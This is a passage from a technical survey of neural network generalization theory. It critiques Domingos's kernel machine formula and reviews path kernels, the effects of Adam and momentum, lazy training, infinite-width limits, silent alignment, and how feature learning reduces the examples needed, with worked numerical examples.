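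The coefficient can also be very large when positive and negative similarities nearly cancel. Suppose −ℓ′ᵢ is 1 for one unit of time while the similarity is 1, and then 0.2 for another unit while the similarity is −0.9. The example contributes 1 − 0.18 = 0.82 to the output and the path kernel is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the coefficient is 8.2, even though the error never exceeded 1. This happens because a weighted average can lie far from the numbers averaged when some weights are negative. The sum before dividing by the path kernel has none of these problems.

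Computing the path kernel also requires training the network, unlike computing the infinite-width NTK. The path kernel uses the gradients at every set of weights the model passes through during training, and these depend on the labels, the starting weights and the learning rate. Anyone who has these gradients already has the trained network and can compute its predictions directly. Swapping two labels can change the path kernel but not the infinite-width NTK.

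The formula also holds for whatever function training reaches. In the one-parameter model, it reduces to the fundamental theorem of calculus, h(1) − h(0) = ∫ h′(w) dw, which holds for every smooth h. A designer could choose h so that the output on the new input ends at 5 or at −5. Likewise, the formula would hold both for a network that had learned to add numbers of any length and for one that had memorized a table of sums. The formula alone therefore doesn't limit how a network extends a concept, and any limit would have to come from the architecture, the data and the path that training takes.

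*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* applies the formula to image generators trained against a detector of fakes, which sometimes collapse into producing only a few kinds of image. The formula shows how a dominant correction can spread to many outputs through gradient similarity, but the paper acknowledges that it does not explain why some corrections come to dominate.

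Domingos's conclusions look weaker because the superposition formula for the weights, though correct, doesn't let anyone compute a prediction as a sum of similarities from the final weights alone. In a linear model, the output at an input x is the dot product of the weights with a fixed gradient (that of the output with respect to the weights), so a sum of examples in the weights becomes a sum of similarities in the output. But in a nonlinear network, the gradient at x changes during training, and the final weights do not contain the earlier gradients.

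His conclusion about representations depends on what "predefined" means. The designer fixes the function whose gradients serve as features, but those gradients also depend on the weights, and the gradients at the trained weights may group inputs quite differently from those at the starting weights. The architecture fixes the range of possible gradient features in advance only in the sense that it also fixes the range of possible hidden representations. The formula is therefore compatible with a network learning a useful new representation, and measurements on trained networks show that their representations do change.

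How brittle a kernel machine is depends on its kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, predictions fade to a constant far from the training data, while with a plain dot product they continue along a straight line indefinitely. Domingos points out that inputs far apart in the ordinary sense can be close in gradient space, such as the peaks of a sine wave. To predict where a network will fail, one would need to know which inputs are far from the training data under the network's own kernel.

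The best defense of Domingos's result gives up the division and keeps the sum. In the limit of small steps, every change in a prediction is a sum of corrections from training examples, each weighted by gradient similarity. This rules out any change in the output at x if the gradient there is at right angles to the gradients of all the training examples throughout training. The sum also assigns each part of a prediction to a particular example, which the finished weights do not.

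That seems right, but an example's term measures what it contributed in one training run, not how much the prediction would change if one retrained without it. For example, if two near-duplicate examples have label +1 and the kernel stays constant during training, each contributes about half of the output on a third near-duplicate. If one of them were missing from the training set, the other would have to correct the whole error, and the output would still be about 1. When the kernel can change, removing an example may also alter the similarities between all the others and x.

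### Fixing the coefficients

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, recommend stopping before the division. They point out that at every instant of training, the network's rate of change is exactly a kernel machine. Its kernel is the current tangent kernel, and its coefficients are the current loss derivatives, which do not depend on x. The trained model is the starting function plus the integral over training of these machines, each with its own kernel.

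They also prove a version for steps of finite size. If step k has size ηₖ, the integral becomes a sum over steps, with an error of the order of the sum of the ηₖ². The formula treats the output as a linear function of the weights within each step, so the sum is exact for a model that is linear in its weights. For other models, the guarantee depends heavily on the step size. A thousand steps of size 0.001 give a sum of squares of 0.001, but a thousand steps of size 0.1 give 10, which guarantees very little. The theorem requires a smooth model, which rules out ReLU networks.

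Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, tried to get a single kernel machine whose coefficients do not depend on x. Their condition is that the loss derivative for each example keeps the same sign throughout training. The logistic loss meets this condition, and so does the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf), which charges nothing once an example is right by a wide enough margin. With the squared loss, the sign changes whenever an output overshoots its target. Given the condition, one can put the size of the derivative into the kernel and leave only its sign outside:

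K_w(x, xᵢ) = ∫ |ℓ′ᵢ| Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

For labels of ±1 and the losses just mentioned, the coefficients are then simply the labels.

Chen et al.'s theorem removes the dependence on x from the coefficients, but its weighted kernel generally lacks the symmetry that a kernel must have, because the factor |ℓ′ᵢ| belongs only to the second input. Suppose two training examples, A and B, have a constant gradient similarity of 0.5, and that their loss derivatives add up over training to 2 for A, which is hard to learn, and 0.4 for B. Then K_w(B, A) is 1, but K_w(A, B) is 0.2. A new input has no label and hence no loss derivative, so it cannot be the second input. Chen et al. concede in a remark that the kernel is valid only when the size of the derivative is constant, as it is early in training with the hinge loss, before any example reaches the margin.

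Their theorem also covers training with a penalty on the size of the last layer's weights. The penalty multiplies the starting function by e^(−λT), where λ is the penalty's strength and T is the training time, so eventually the corrections alone determine the output. In the infinite-width limit, where the kernel is constant and symmetric, they prove that a network trained with the hinge loss and this penalty matches a support vector machine, a kernel machine that gives weight only to training examples it misclassifies or classifies correctly by no more than the margin.

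The equivalence shows that two models can share a kernel and still extend a classification differently. Chen and colleagues used the kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and calculated how much every pixel could change with the label guaranteed to stay the same. Kernel regression without a penalty and the support vector machine were both 99.95% accurate, but the guaranteed amount was about 240 times larger for the support vector machine, which differed in both the loss and the penalty. These amounts are lower bounds, so the true ones may differ by less.

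### An exact kernel for finite steps

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, sought a formula that is exact and uses a genuine kernel. A real training step moves the weights along a straight line. The training gradients that set the direction stay fixed during the step, but the gradient at a new input changes as the weights move. So Bell and colleagues average the new input's gradient over the line and take its dot product with the fixed training gradients.

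The one-parameter model shows why this works. Suppose again that the output on the training example is w, with label 1, and that the output on a new input is w². A step of size 0.5 from w = 0 takes w to 0.5 and the new output from 0 to 0.25. The derivative of w² is 0 at the start, so the discrete formula predicts no change. The average derivative between 0 and 0.5 is 0.5, and multiplying this by the movement of 0.5 gives the actual change, 0.25.

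Treating the two kinds of input differently would again break the symmetry. Bell and his co-authors restore it by tagging each input as a training input or not. The feature vector of a tagged training input is its gradient at the start of the step, and that of any other input is its gradient at each point along the line. The resulting kernel is symmetric and positive definite, but the same picture has one feature vector as a training input and another as a new input.

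This gives one kernel machine per training step. They can be merged into a single one only if the loss derivatives are the same at every step. For classifiers, the researchers meet this condition by taking the outputs to be the logarithms of the predicted class probabilities. The standard cross-entropy loss is minus the log-probability of the correct class, so its derivative with respect to that output is always −1. They also set the last layer's weights to zero at the start, which makes the initial output the same for every input. With these two choices, neither b nor the coefficients depend on x.

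An example the model already classifies perfectly keeps the same coefficient as one it gets wrong, because the error is now included in the kernel. With two classes, the gradient of the correct class's log-probability is (1 − p) times the gradient of the score from which the network computes the probability p. When p is 0.99, the example's feature vector is therefore a hundredth of the score's gradient. This fits what Bell and colleagues saw in their kernel, where some examples near the boundary between classes had unusually large values. They attribute this to the fact that late in training only the examples the model still gets wrong contribute to the gradient.

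The loss derivatives and the kernel both depend on which quantity is treated as the model's output. If it is the raw score, the loss derivative is p − 1, which shrinks as the model learns. Domingos uses the probability p itself, for which the derivative is −1/p. The two outputs have different gradients and therefore different kernels, although the network and its training are the same. The kernel is not unique even for a fixed output. Bell and his co-authors note that one could move between two successive sets of weights by changing one weight at a time instead of following a straight line, and the resulting kernel machine would have the same outputs. Two inputs can therefore have different similarities under two exact descriptions of the same model.

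Their numerical check used three clusters of 1,000 points each in 100 dimensions and a ReLU network with one hidden layer. They approximated the average along each training step using 100 points along the step, and the kernel machine reproduced the network's outputs to machine precision. For a convolutional network trained on images of handwritten digits, they saved the weights at every step and used 200 points per step. With only one point per step, which amounts to the earlier discrete formula, the predictions visibly differed from the network's, so the approximation error in the older formulas is not negligible at realistic step sizes. The close agreement of the exact kernel confirms the algebra and the code, but it is not evidence that the tested networks are more kernel-like than others, because the theorem guarantees agreement for every network that meets its conditions.

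The kernel is more informative. In the cluster experiment, its values did not follow ordinary distance. When the researchers kept the kernel and refitted the coefficients, the classifier was highly confident in regions far from any training point. A Gaussian kernel would not behave this way, which is another reason not to assume that calling a network a "kernel machine" tells us how it behaves far from its data. Bell and his co-authors conclude that the network mostly fits a spatial transformation of its inputs, then does a trivial calculation. Domingos thought the formula cast doubt on a similar view of representation learning.

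### Random batches, momentum and Adam

In practice, people rarely train a large network on all its examples at every step. They use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch, and most methods modify the step further. Domingos noted that random batches only switch each example's term on and off over time, but this still assumes infinitely small steps. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel proved versions of the formula for a finite step size η by replacing SGD with a continuous random process that has nearly the same averages. The expected output is then the starting output plus the expected sum of corrections, with an error of order η. The expectation is over the random choice of batches, so the theorem describes the average of many runs, not the prediction of a single run. The theorem also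 requires smooth networks, and the paper leaves a rigorous extension to the ReLU for future work.

Momentum carries part of each training step over into later ones, so in the formula a correction made at time s still affects the output at a later time t. This effect decays exponentially, and at the common momentum setting of 0.9 it falls to about a third after ten steps. The similarity is the dot product of the gradient at x at time t and the gradient at the training example at time s. Swapping the two inputs generally changes this number, so it is not a kernel in the strict sense.

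RMSprop and Adam, two popular optimizers, change the similarity in another way. Both keep a running estimate of the typical size of the loss gradient for each parameter and divide that parameter's step by it. Adam also uses momentum. If pⱼ is the running size for parameter j, and gⱼ(x) is the derivative of the output at x with respect to that parameter, the similarity becomes

K_p(x, x′) = Σⱼ gⱼ(x) gⱼ(x′) / pⱼ

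Parameters with large past gradients therefore count for less. (Here pⱼ is a root mean square. The printed theorem for RMSprop omits the square root, although it appears in the proof.)

This can change the label a model gives to a new case. Extend the two-cue model to four cues:

f(x) = 2w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

The two training examples are (1, 1, 1, 1) with label +1 and (−1, −1, −1, −1) with label −1, and all the weights start at zero. The loss gradient for the first cue is always twice as large as for each of the others, so gradient descent moves w₁ twice as far. Adam divides each gradient by a running average of its size, which cancels the factor of 2, so all four weights move equally. (This ignores the tiny constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero, and assumes that every step uses both examples.) Suppose that in a new case the strong first cue is positive and the three weak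 ones are negative.

| Method | Weight of a matching first cue in the similarity | Weight of each other matching cue | Function at a perfect fit | Output on (1, −1, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 4 | 1 | (4x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/7 | +0.14 |
| Adam | 2 | 1 | (2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/5 | −0.20 |

Two models, one trained with gradient descent and the other with Adam, share the same architecture, data and starting weights, and both fit the training examples perfectly. The gradient descent model relies on the one strong cue, while the Adam model relies on the three weak ones. The plain tangent kernel, computed from the architecture alone, predicts only the gradient descent result. The similarity therefore has to include the optimizer to describe how a network extends a concept.

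The theorem for Adam has a weaker guarantee than the one for SGD, with an error of order √η instead of η. For η = 0.001, those orders are about 0.03 and 0.001, before multiplying by unknown constants. The proof also assumes that Adam's running estimates average over more steps as the step size shrinks, but in practice people usually keep the averaging settings fixed.

### Curvature and noise

Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, calculate the next terms, which reduce the error to order η². For ordinary gradient descent there is one extra term. It has the same form as the main sum but carries a factor of η/2 and uses a different similarity:

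K_cur(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · H∇f(x′)

Here H is the Hessian of the loss, the table of its second derivatives. It measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction, so similarity along sharply curved directions counts for more. This quantity is symmetric but not always positive definite, because a network's loss can curve downwards in some directions.

In the simplest example, a single weight starts at 0 and has the target 1. With the squared loss ½(w − 1)² and ten steps of size 0.1, gradient descent reaches 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.651. Gradient flow over the same total time reaches 0.632. Adding the curvature term to the flow gives 0.650, which removes most of the difference.

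Random batches make the weights jitter, which shifts the average output if the output is a curved function of the weights. For instance, if w varies around an average of 0, the average of w² is positive. In the formula of Guo and colleagues, this shift is proportional to η and to the variance of the batch gradients, so it is roughly proportional to η divided by the batch size. It depends on how the output at x curves as the weights change, and contains no dot product between the gradient at x and the gradient of a training example. The best reply on Domingos's behalf therefore needs a qualification, because with finite steps and random batches, the average prediction is a sum of corrections passed on by gradient similarity plus this small shift.

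The same effects appear for SGD with momentum, with the decaying memory included. The researchers also bound how far one run's prediction is likely to stray from the average.

### The error that remains after training

None of these formulas limits what the final function can be, but a theorem in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* seems to. It concerns the null space of the tangent kernel at the end of training, which is made up of the eigenfunctions with eigenvalue zero. These are patterns that no small change of the weights can produce. The three-cycle wave discussed earlier, for example, lies in the null space of the infinitely wide two-layer ReLU kernel without biases. The theorem covers SGD with the squared loss. If the expected loss has almost stopped changing, the remaining difference between the model and the true function lies close to the null space,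 with probability approaching 1 as the step size shrinks. On this account, a trained network's errors on new cases consist of patterns that its final kernel cannot represent.

Let Δ(x) be the remaining error on input x. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, the loss falls at a rate proportional to the average of Δ(x)K(x, x′)Δ(x′) over all pairs of inputs. This average is a sum over the eigenfunctions of K, where each term is the eigenvalue times the squared coefficient of that eigenfunction in the error. Every term is positive or zero, so if the loss has stopped falling, the error can contain only eigenfunctions with eigenvalue zero. If the loss has only nearly stopped falling, an eigenfunction with a very small eigenvalue can still account for a large error.

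The proof depends on taking the loss to be the squared error averaged over the whole distribution of possible inputs. Actual training uses the error on a finite sample, so the same argument applies only to the errors on the training examples. If the model fits every example, those errors are zero, and we can't conclude anything from the argument about its errors on new inputs.

The two-cue model with a = 2 and b = 1 shows the difference. Suppose the true category is the first cue, x₁, and all four combinations of the cues are equally likely. After training on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the model computes 0.8x₁ + 0.2x₂, so the remaining error is 0.2x₁ − 0.2x₂. Both x₁ and x₂ are eigenfunctions of the kernel over the four inputs, with eigenvalues 4 and 1, so none of this error lies in the null space, and the model could represent the true category exactly. It is wrong by 0.4 on (1, −1) only because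 the two cues had the same value in each training example.

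## Theory of how training changes the kernel

The sum-over-examples formulas hold however the tangent kernel changes during training, so they leave open what it changes into. In the two-cue model the kernel could not change at all, because the designer fixed the constants a and b. If training adjusts those constants too, the model becomes a small network with four parameters:

f(x) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂

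The derivative of the output is v₁x₁ with respect to u₁ and u₁x₁ with respect to v₁, and likewise for the second cue. The tangent kernel is therefore

K(x, x′) = (u₁² + v₁²)x₁x₁′ + (u₂² + v₂²)x₂x₂′

Suppose all four parameters start at 0.1. Both sums of squares are then 0.02, and a correction at (1, 1) spreads equally to (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a kernel value of 0.02 for each. The network is then trained on one example, (1, 0) with label 1. The second cue is zero in this example, so u₂ and v₂ stay at 0.1, while u₁ and v₁ grow together until both equal 1. The kernel value between (1, 1) and (1, 0) is now 2, but between (1, 1) and (0, 1) it is still 0.02, so training has made (1, 1) much more similar to (1, 0) than to (0, 1).

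This affects how the network extends the next example it learns. Further training on (1, 1) alone, with label 2, makes each product uᵢvᵢ grow in proportion to its own size. The first product therefore stays 100 times as large as the second, and the network ends at 1.98x₁ + 0.02x₂. An untrained copy of the network trained only on this example ends at x₁ + x₂. Both networks fit (1, 1) perfectly, but on (0, 1) the first outputs 0.02 and the second outputs 1.

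### Why the scale of the output matters

The kernel changes this much only because the weights start small. We can compare different starting weights fairly by subtracting the network's starting output, so that its output always begins at zero, and training again on (1, 0) with label 1.

| Starting weights | First cue's kernel value, before and after | Second cue's kernel value | u₁ and v₁ after training |
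|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 → 2.02 | 0.02 | 1.005 |
| 1 | 2 → 4 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 200 → 202 | 200 | 10.05 |

With starting weights of 10, a movement of 0.05 is enough to fit the label, and the kernel changes by only 1%. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this lazy training and give a criterion for it. Let E be the error at the start, S the size of the output's gradient with respect to the weights, and C the size of its second derivative. To remove the error, the weights have to move by about E/S. This movement changes the gradient by about CE/S, which as a fraction of the gradient is

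EC/S²

If this fraction is far below 1, the model fits its data before its gradients have changed much. In the four-parameter network, E and C are both 1 and S² is twice the square of the starting weight. Starting weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 therefore give fractions of 50, 0.5 and 0.005, respectively.

Multiplying a model's output by a large number α has the same effect as starting with large weights. S and C both grow by a factor of α, so the fraction falls as 1/α, provided the starting output stays near zero. Chizat and his co-authors prove that this makes essentially any smooth model lazy, however few parameters it has. If the learning rate shrinks as 1/α² to keep the speed of learning comparable, then over a fixed training time the weights move by order 1/α, and the outputs stay within order 1/α of the linearized model's. For the squared loss, and a model flexible enough to fit any labels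 near its starting point, these bounds hold until the end of training.

The infinite-width theorems are a special case. Chizat and colleagues consider a network that sums m hidden units, whose starting outputs average zero, and multiplies the sum by a factor c(m). They show that EC/S² is then at most of order 1/√m + 1/(m c(m)). As the network gets wider, this bound goes to zero if c(m) = 1/√m but not if c(m) = 1/m, which matches the earlier estimates of how far the weights must move under each scaling.

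Another experiment tested whether lazy training is useful. A network with three ReLU units generated the labels, and a larger two-layer network was trained to predict them from 100-dimensional inputs. The test error grew with the variance of the larger network's starting weights, until it matched the error of the linearized model. In two dimensions, plots of the weights showed that a network with small starting weights found the directions of the three units, while a network with large starting weights fitted the same data without finding those directions.

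### Two kinds of infinite-width limit

Chizat and colleagues' bound leaves open whether an infinitely wide network can fall between a constant kernel and full feature learning. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved that it cannot for a large family of scalings. In this family, the factor multiplying each layer's weights, the variance of the starting weights and the learning rate each depend on the width n through a power of n. Yang and Hu exclude scalings in which the network's values grow without limit, which are useless in practice, and those in which the function never changes. For the remaining scalings, training changes the output of each unit in the last hidden layer by about n^(−r), where r can be calculated from the chosen powers.

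If r is 0, training changes the hidden units, and the similarities between inputs in the last hidden layer, by amounts that do not shrink with width. If r is positive, the limiting network learns by gradient descent with a fixed kernel. The scaling that Jacot and colleagues used has r = 1/2. Dividing the output of a two-layer network by n, with a learning rate proportional to n, gives r = 0.

The theorem covers fully connected networks with the tanh nonlinearity or a smooth approximation to the ReLU, trained for a number of steps that does not grow with the width. It fails for some linear networks. If a network has one linear hidden layer and only the first layer is trained, the hidden units can change substantially while the kernel stays constant, because the gradients depend only on the frozen output weights.

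The standard setup without an explicit factor, which Lee and colleagues had already covered, also has r = 1/2, because the learning rate must shrink as 1/n to prevent a blow-up. Yang and Hu stress that this describes the infinite-width limit, and that networks of ordinary width set up this way do learn features. For wide networks they propose a different scaling, the maximal update parametrization, in which every layer changes as much as it can without blowing up. On two tasks that depend on learned features, infinitely wide networks with this scaling did better than both the infinite-width NTK and finite networks.

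In a fixed-kernel limit, the current outputs and the next training example determine the next change in the function. Yang and Hu argue informally that this can't be true with feature learning, and the four-parameter network confirms it. The network computes x₁ + x₂ when all four weights are 1, and also when u₁ = 10, v₁ = 0.1 and the other two weights are 1. The kernel weights the two cues equally in the first case, but in the second it weights x₁ about 50 times as heavily as x₂. The same new example would lead to different functions, even though the two networks agree on every input beforehand. So knowing all of a network's current outputs is not enough to predict how it will extend a concept it has yet to learn.

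### When the kernel settles before the loss falls

If the kernel changes while the network fits its data, the final function generally mixes the effects of many kernels. One exception is when the kernel changes only by a constant factor, because that factor cancels in the kernel regression formula K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹y. So if the kernel takes its final shape first, and only then grows and moves the function away from zero, the result is the same as if the final kernel had been in place from the start.

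Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, use the term silent alignment for the kernel turning towards the task while the loss is still nearly flat. They prove that if training follows this pattern, the trained network matches kernel regression with its final kernel, up to an error that vanishes as the starting weights approach zero.

The four-parameter network shows why small starting weights produce the pattern. At the start, half of a small correction at (1, 1) reaches (1, 0). The network is then trained on (1, 0) with label 1, from weights of 0.1. When the output there reaches 0.1, the loss has fallen by only 17%, but 91% of a small correction at (1, 1) would already reach (1, 0). With starting weights of 0.01, the share is 99.9% at the same output. When the weights start small, the kernel grows for a long time while the output is still close to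 zero.

Atanasov and his co-authors work out the details for a linear network with one hidden layer, f(x) = a · Wx, that learns a linear target of strength s along a direction β. Its kernel is

K(x, x′) = (Wx) · (Wx′) + ‖a‖² x · x′

The second term treats all directions alike. The first can come to favour β, because W grows almost entirely along β when the starting weights are tiny. This alignment takes a time of about 1/s, however small the weights are, whereas the loss starts to fall only after about (1/s) log(s/σ²), where σ sets the size of the starting weights. The final kernel is proportional to x · x′ + (β · x)(β · x′), so similarity along β counts twice as much as equal similarity along any perpendicular direction. In a linear network with L layers, it counts L times as much.

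In networks with three or more layers, smaller starting weights delay both the alignment and the fall in the loss, so theory no longer guarantees a clear gap between them. In simulations, the alignment still came first.

The analysis assumes whitened data, meaning inputs transformed to vary equally in every direction. With ordinary data, the kernel first turns towards directions in which the inputs vary a lot and has to turn again while the loss falls, so regression with the final kernel can differ from the network. A single training example is enough to cause such a difference in the four-parameter network, whose kernel often keeps turning throughout training. When this network starts from weights of 0.1 and is trained on (2, 1) with label 1, it learns 0.466x₁ + 0.068x₂. Regression with the final kernel gives 0.482x₁ + 0.035x₂, which is fairly close, while regression with the starting kernel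 gives 0.4x₁ + 0.2x₂.

Experiments with nonlinear networks gave similar results. Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. Its kernel stopped changing direction at about time 50, and the loss began to fall at about time 300. The final kernel reproduced the trained network's predictions well, but the initial kernel did not. On CIFAR-10 images without whitening, the final kernel reproduced the predictions less accurately, but still much better than the initial kernel did.

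Where silent alignment holds, it gives a single symmetric kernel with coefficients that do not depend on the new input, which Domingos's formula does not. Unlike the infinite-width NTK, this kernel depends on the labels, so training a network to sort pictures by animal produces a different similarity from training it separately to sort the same pictures by background.

### How many examples feature learning saves

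A kernel that adapts to the labels can reduce the number of examples a network needs, and for some targets theorists can calculate by how much. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, consider inputs with d independent, normally distributed coordinates. The target is a polynomial of degree p that depends on only r directions in this space, with r much smaller than d. Earlier work had shown that infinite-width NTK methods need about d^p examples for polynomials of degree p, even when very few directions matter. Damian and his co-authors prove that a two-layer ReLU network needs only about

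d²r + dr^p

With 100 coordinates, 2 relevant directions and degree 4, the count of examples is 100 million for the kernel and 21,600 for the network. These figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the requirements grow, not how many examples are actually needed.

The inputs vary equally in all directions, so the network has to learn from the labels which directions matter. In the proof, it does so in a single step. The algorithm first subtracts the best linear fit from the labels. It then takes one large gradient step on the first layer, with a penalty on the weights that cancels their random starting values. To leading order, this step replaces each unit's weight vector w by a multiple of Hw, where H is the target's matrix of second derivatives, averaged over all inputs. Directions along which the target does not vary contribute nothing to H, so all the weight vectors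 now lie in the space of relevant directions. Finally, the algorithm draws new biases and trains only the output layer. This last stage is regression with fixed features, so the theorem is about a kernel method whose kernel comes from one step of feature learning.

The learned directions also help with other tasks. If a new target depends on the same r directions, retraining the output layer takes only about r^p examples (16 in the numerical case above), regardless of d. With a fixed kernel, the number of examples needed would again grow as d^p.

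The theorem requires H to pick up all r directions. If z is the input along one direction, the target z² − 1 meets this condition because its second derivative is 2 everywhere. The target z³ − 3z doesn't, because its second derivative is 6z, which averages to zero. Damian and colleagues show that without the condition, gradient-trained networks need at least about d^(p/2) examples to learn some polynomials of a single direction. This lower bound relies on the heuristic of treating random sampling errors as if an adversary had chosen them. The theorem concerns a modified training procedure, so it proves that gradient descent can gain this much by changing the kernel, but doesn't establish how much ordinary training gains.

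Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson (2022), in *Long-Tailed Learning Requires Feature Learning*, give an example closer to everyday categories. They divide a vocabulary of 150 words into 5 concepts of 30 words each, such as dairy or vegetables. They then generate artificial sentences from sequences of 9 concepts, picking a random word for each concept. There are 1,000 categories. In the basic version, each has one common sequence, used for five training sentences, and one rare sequence, used for only one. The test is to classify new sentences from the rare sequences.

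Word overlap barely helps. Two sentences from the same rare sequence share a word in the same position only about a quarter of the time, while a test sentence shares one by chance with about 350 of the 6,000 training sentences. To classify the test sentence, a learner has to treat butter and cheese as interchangeable, which it can learn to do from the common sentences.

Laurent and his co-authors prove that for any feature map chosen in advance, labeling each test sentence like its most similar training sentence fails at least 98.4% of the time, on average over all possible divisions of the vocabulary and all choices of sequences. They also tested several methods:

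| Method | Correct, 1 rare training sentence per category | Correct, 5 rare training sentences per category |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.8% | 100% |
| Most similar example, features learned by the network | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Most similar example, best kernel chosen in advance | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| Support vector machine, same kernel | 0.6% | 4.2% |

The second row shows most clearly that the gain comes from a better similarity rather than a more sophisticated way of using it. The simple rule of copying the label of the most similar example fails with the fixed kernel but works almost perfectly with the network's features. The network learns this similarity from common cases and applies it to rare ones.

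A fixed kernel can handle rare cases well if it is built with knowledge of the concepts. For any single task, a feature map that replaces each word by its concept solves the task perfectly. The theorem applies when whoever chooses the kernel doesn't know the concepts. The network also had some help from its designers, who made it process every word with the same small subnetwork. Laurent and colleagues point out that the network's learned features would also fail if the division into concepts changed and the features stayed the same.

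### Recent theories of the passage between regimes

More recent theory tries to describe what happens between a small start and a finished set of features. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, begin from the fact that a layer is usually a sum of interchangeable units, such as hidden units or attention heads. They prove that if the layer is smooth and its weights wᵢ are near zero, then its output is approximately

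f(x) ≈ f₀ + Σᵢ wᵢ · A(x)wᵢ

where f₀ is the output at zero weights and A(x) is a table of numbers that depends on the architecture and the input. The formula is quadratic in the weights, so the gradients change in proportion to the weights themselves, and the kernel cannot stay constant as small weights grow. For an attention layer, which combines information from different positions in a text, only the weights that carry the content appear at this order. Those that decide where to look enter at fourth order, so close to zero the layer just averages over positions.

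In many cases the equations reduce to one for competing populations in ecology, and features take off one after another. The four-parameter network, which with uᵢ = vᵢ is one of their examples up to a constant factor, shows how. Suppose it trains on (1, 0) with label 1 and (0, 1) with label 0.5. Writing sᵢ for uᵢvᵢ and yᵢ for the label, training gives

dsᵢ/dt = 2sᵢ(yᵢ − sᵢ)

With starting weights of 0.1, the outputs reach half of their labels at times 2.3 and 3.9. With starting weights of 0.001, they reach half at times 6.9 and 13.1. Between times 6.9 and 13.1, the network has in effect learned one cue, and a correction at (1, 1) would go almost entirely to that cue. If the kernel were constant, both outputs would approach their labels at the same relative speed, because label size would not affect the kernel.

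Ziyin and colleagues use this to explain why the loss can stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly. With very many features, the drops merge into a smooth curve. The smoothness assumption excludes the ReLU, and the quadratic formula is accurate only while the weights remain small. The theory is therefore better evidence about the order in which a network learns features than about the function it computes after training.

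Training can change a kernel by strengthening or weakening existing features, or by combining them into new ones. The four-parameter network can only do the first, since its cues are fixed, while the linear network with a full weight matrix can pick out any direction β. In *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose a simplified statistical model that includes both kinds of change, as rescalings and rotations of a set of features. They intend the model to help pose precise questions about feature learning, not to guarantee how real networks behave. They also distinguish feature learning from the case where a fixed kernel happens to suit the target well. A lazy network may then learn quickly, so fast learning alone doesn't show that its features have changed.

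In *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026) study the kernel at the end of training rather than how it changes along the way. They bound the average squared change in a trained model's predictions when one of its noisy labels is drawn again. The bound is a constant times D/n, where n is the number of examples and D is an effective number of dimensions. When the output is linear in the weights, D is the sum of (μ/(μ + λ))² over the kernel's eigenvalues μ, where λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Each eigenvalue far above λ adds almost 1 to D, and each one far below adds almost nothing. For example, with λ = 0.1, D is 0.93 for a kernel with eigenvalues 2 and 0.02, and 1.81 for one with eigenvalues 2 and 2.

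Earlier bounds of this kind used the kernel at the start of training. Kharel and colleagues use gradients at the trained weights, with a correction for curvature, so their bound is smaller when the network has concentrated its kernel on a few directions. They measure error on the training inputs with fresh label noise, so the bound limits how much a model has fitted noise but does not apply to a new kind of input, such as the conflicting case in the two-cue model.

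### Can a fixed kernel transfer what it learned?

People often train a network on one large task and then adapt it to another with little data. The post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* (GP stands for Gaussian process) led to a long discussion on the forum LessWrong about whether fixed-kernel theory can account for this. Drawing on Yang and Hu, the post argued that fixed-kernel models can't transfer at all. In the infinite-width NTK limit, no individual hidden unit changes during training. A unit that detects cars would therefore have to exist at the start, and a network adapted to a second task would have no better features than an untrained one.

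A reader suggested that a big enough random network might already contain a car detector somewhere, and the writer replied that such units would be far too rare to matter. This fits the formula for a wide network's kernel, which averages over hidden units, so a useful kind of unit contributes only in proportion to how common it is.

Another commenter, johnswentworth, accepted the proof that individual units do not change but doubted the conclusion. He argued that tiny changes in many units could add up to a substantial change in some combination of them, and that researchers who interpret networks often study such combinations. Training on the first task also changes the function from which the second task starts, which affects the solution training reaches when the data allow more than one. He added that fixed kernels seemed to match networks' performance on the original tasks. If features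 were essential for transfer but irrelevant to that performance, the two would need entirely separate explanations, which he found implausible.

The writer conceded that some combinations do change, and instead made the weaker claim that a fixed kernel transfers as little as possible. It can carry over a function but not the knowledge that a feature is relevant. If eyes matter in both tasks, the earlier training helps only if they push the output in the same direction in both, and does harm if the sign is reversed.

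This holds in the four-parameter network. Suppose the first task is (1, 0) with label 1, the second is (1, 1) with label −1, and the weights start at 0.1. The first cue is again the relevant one, but its sign has flipped. To model the usual practice of replacing the output layer, we treat u₁ and u₂ as features and retrain only v₁ and v₂ from zero.

| Second task learned with | Output on (1, 0) | Output on (0, 1) |
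|---|---|---|
| A constant kernel, starting from the first task's function | −0.005 | −0.995 |
| Features unchanged by the first task, new output weights | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Features learned on the first task, new output weights | −0.99 | −0.01 |

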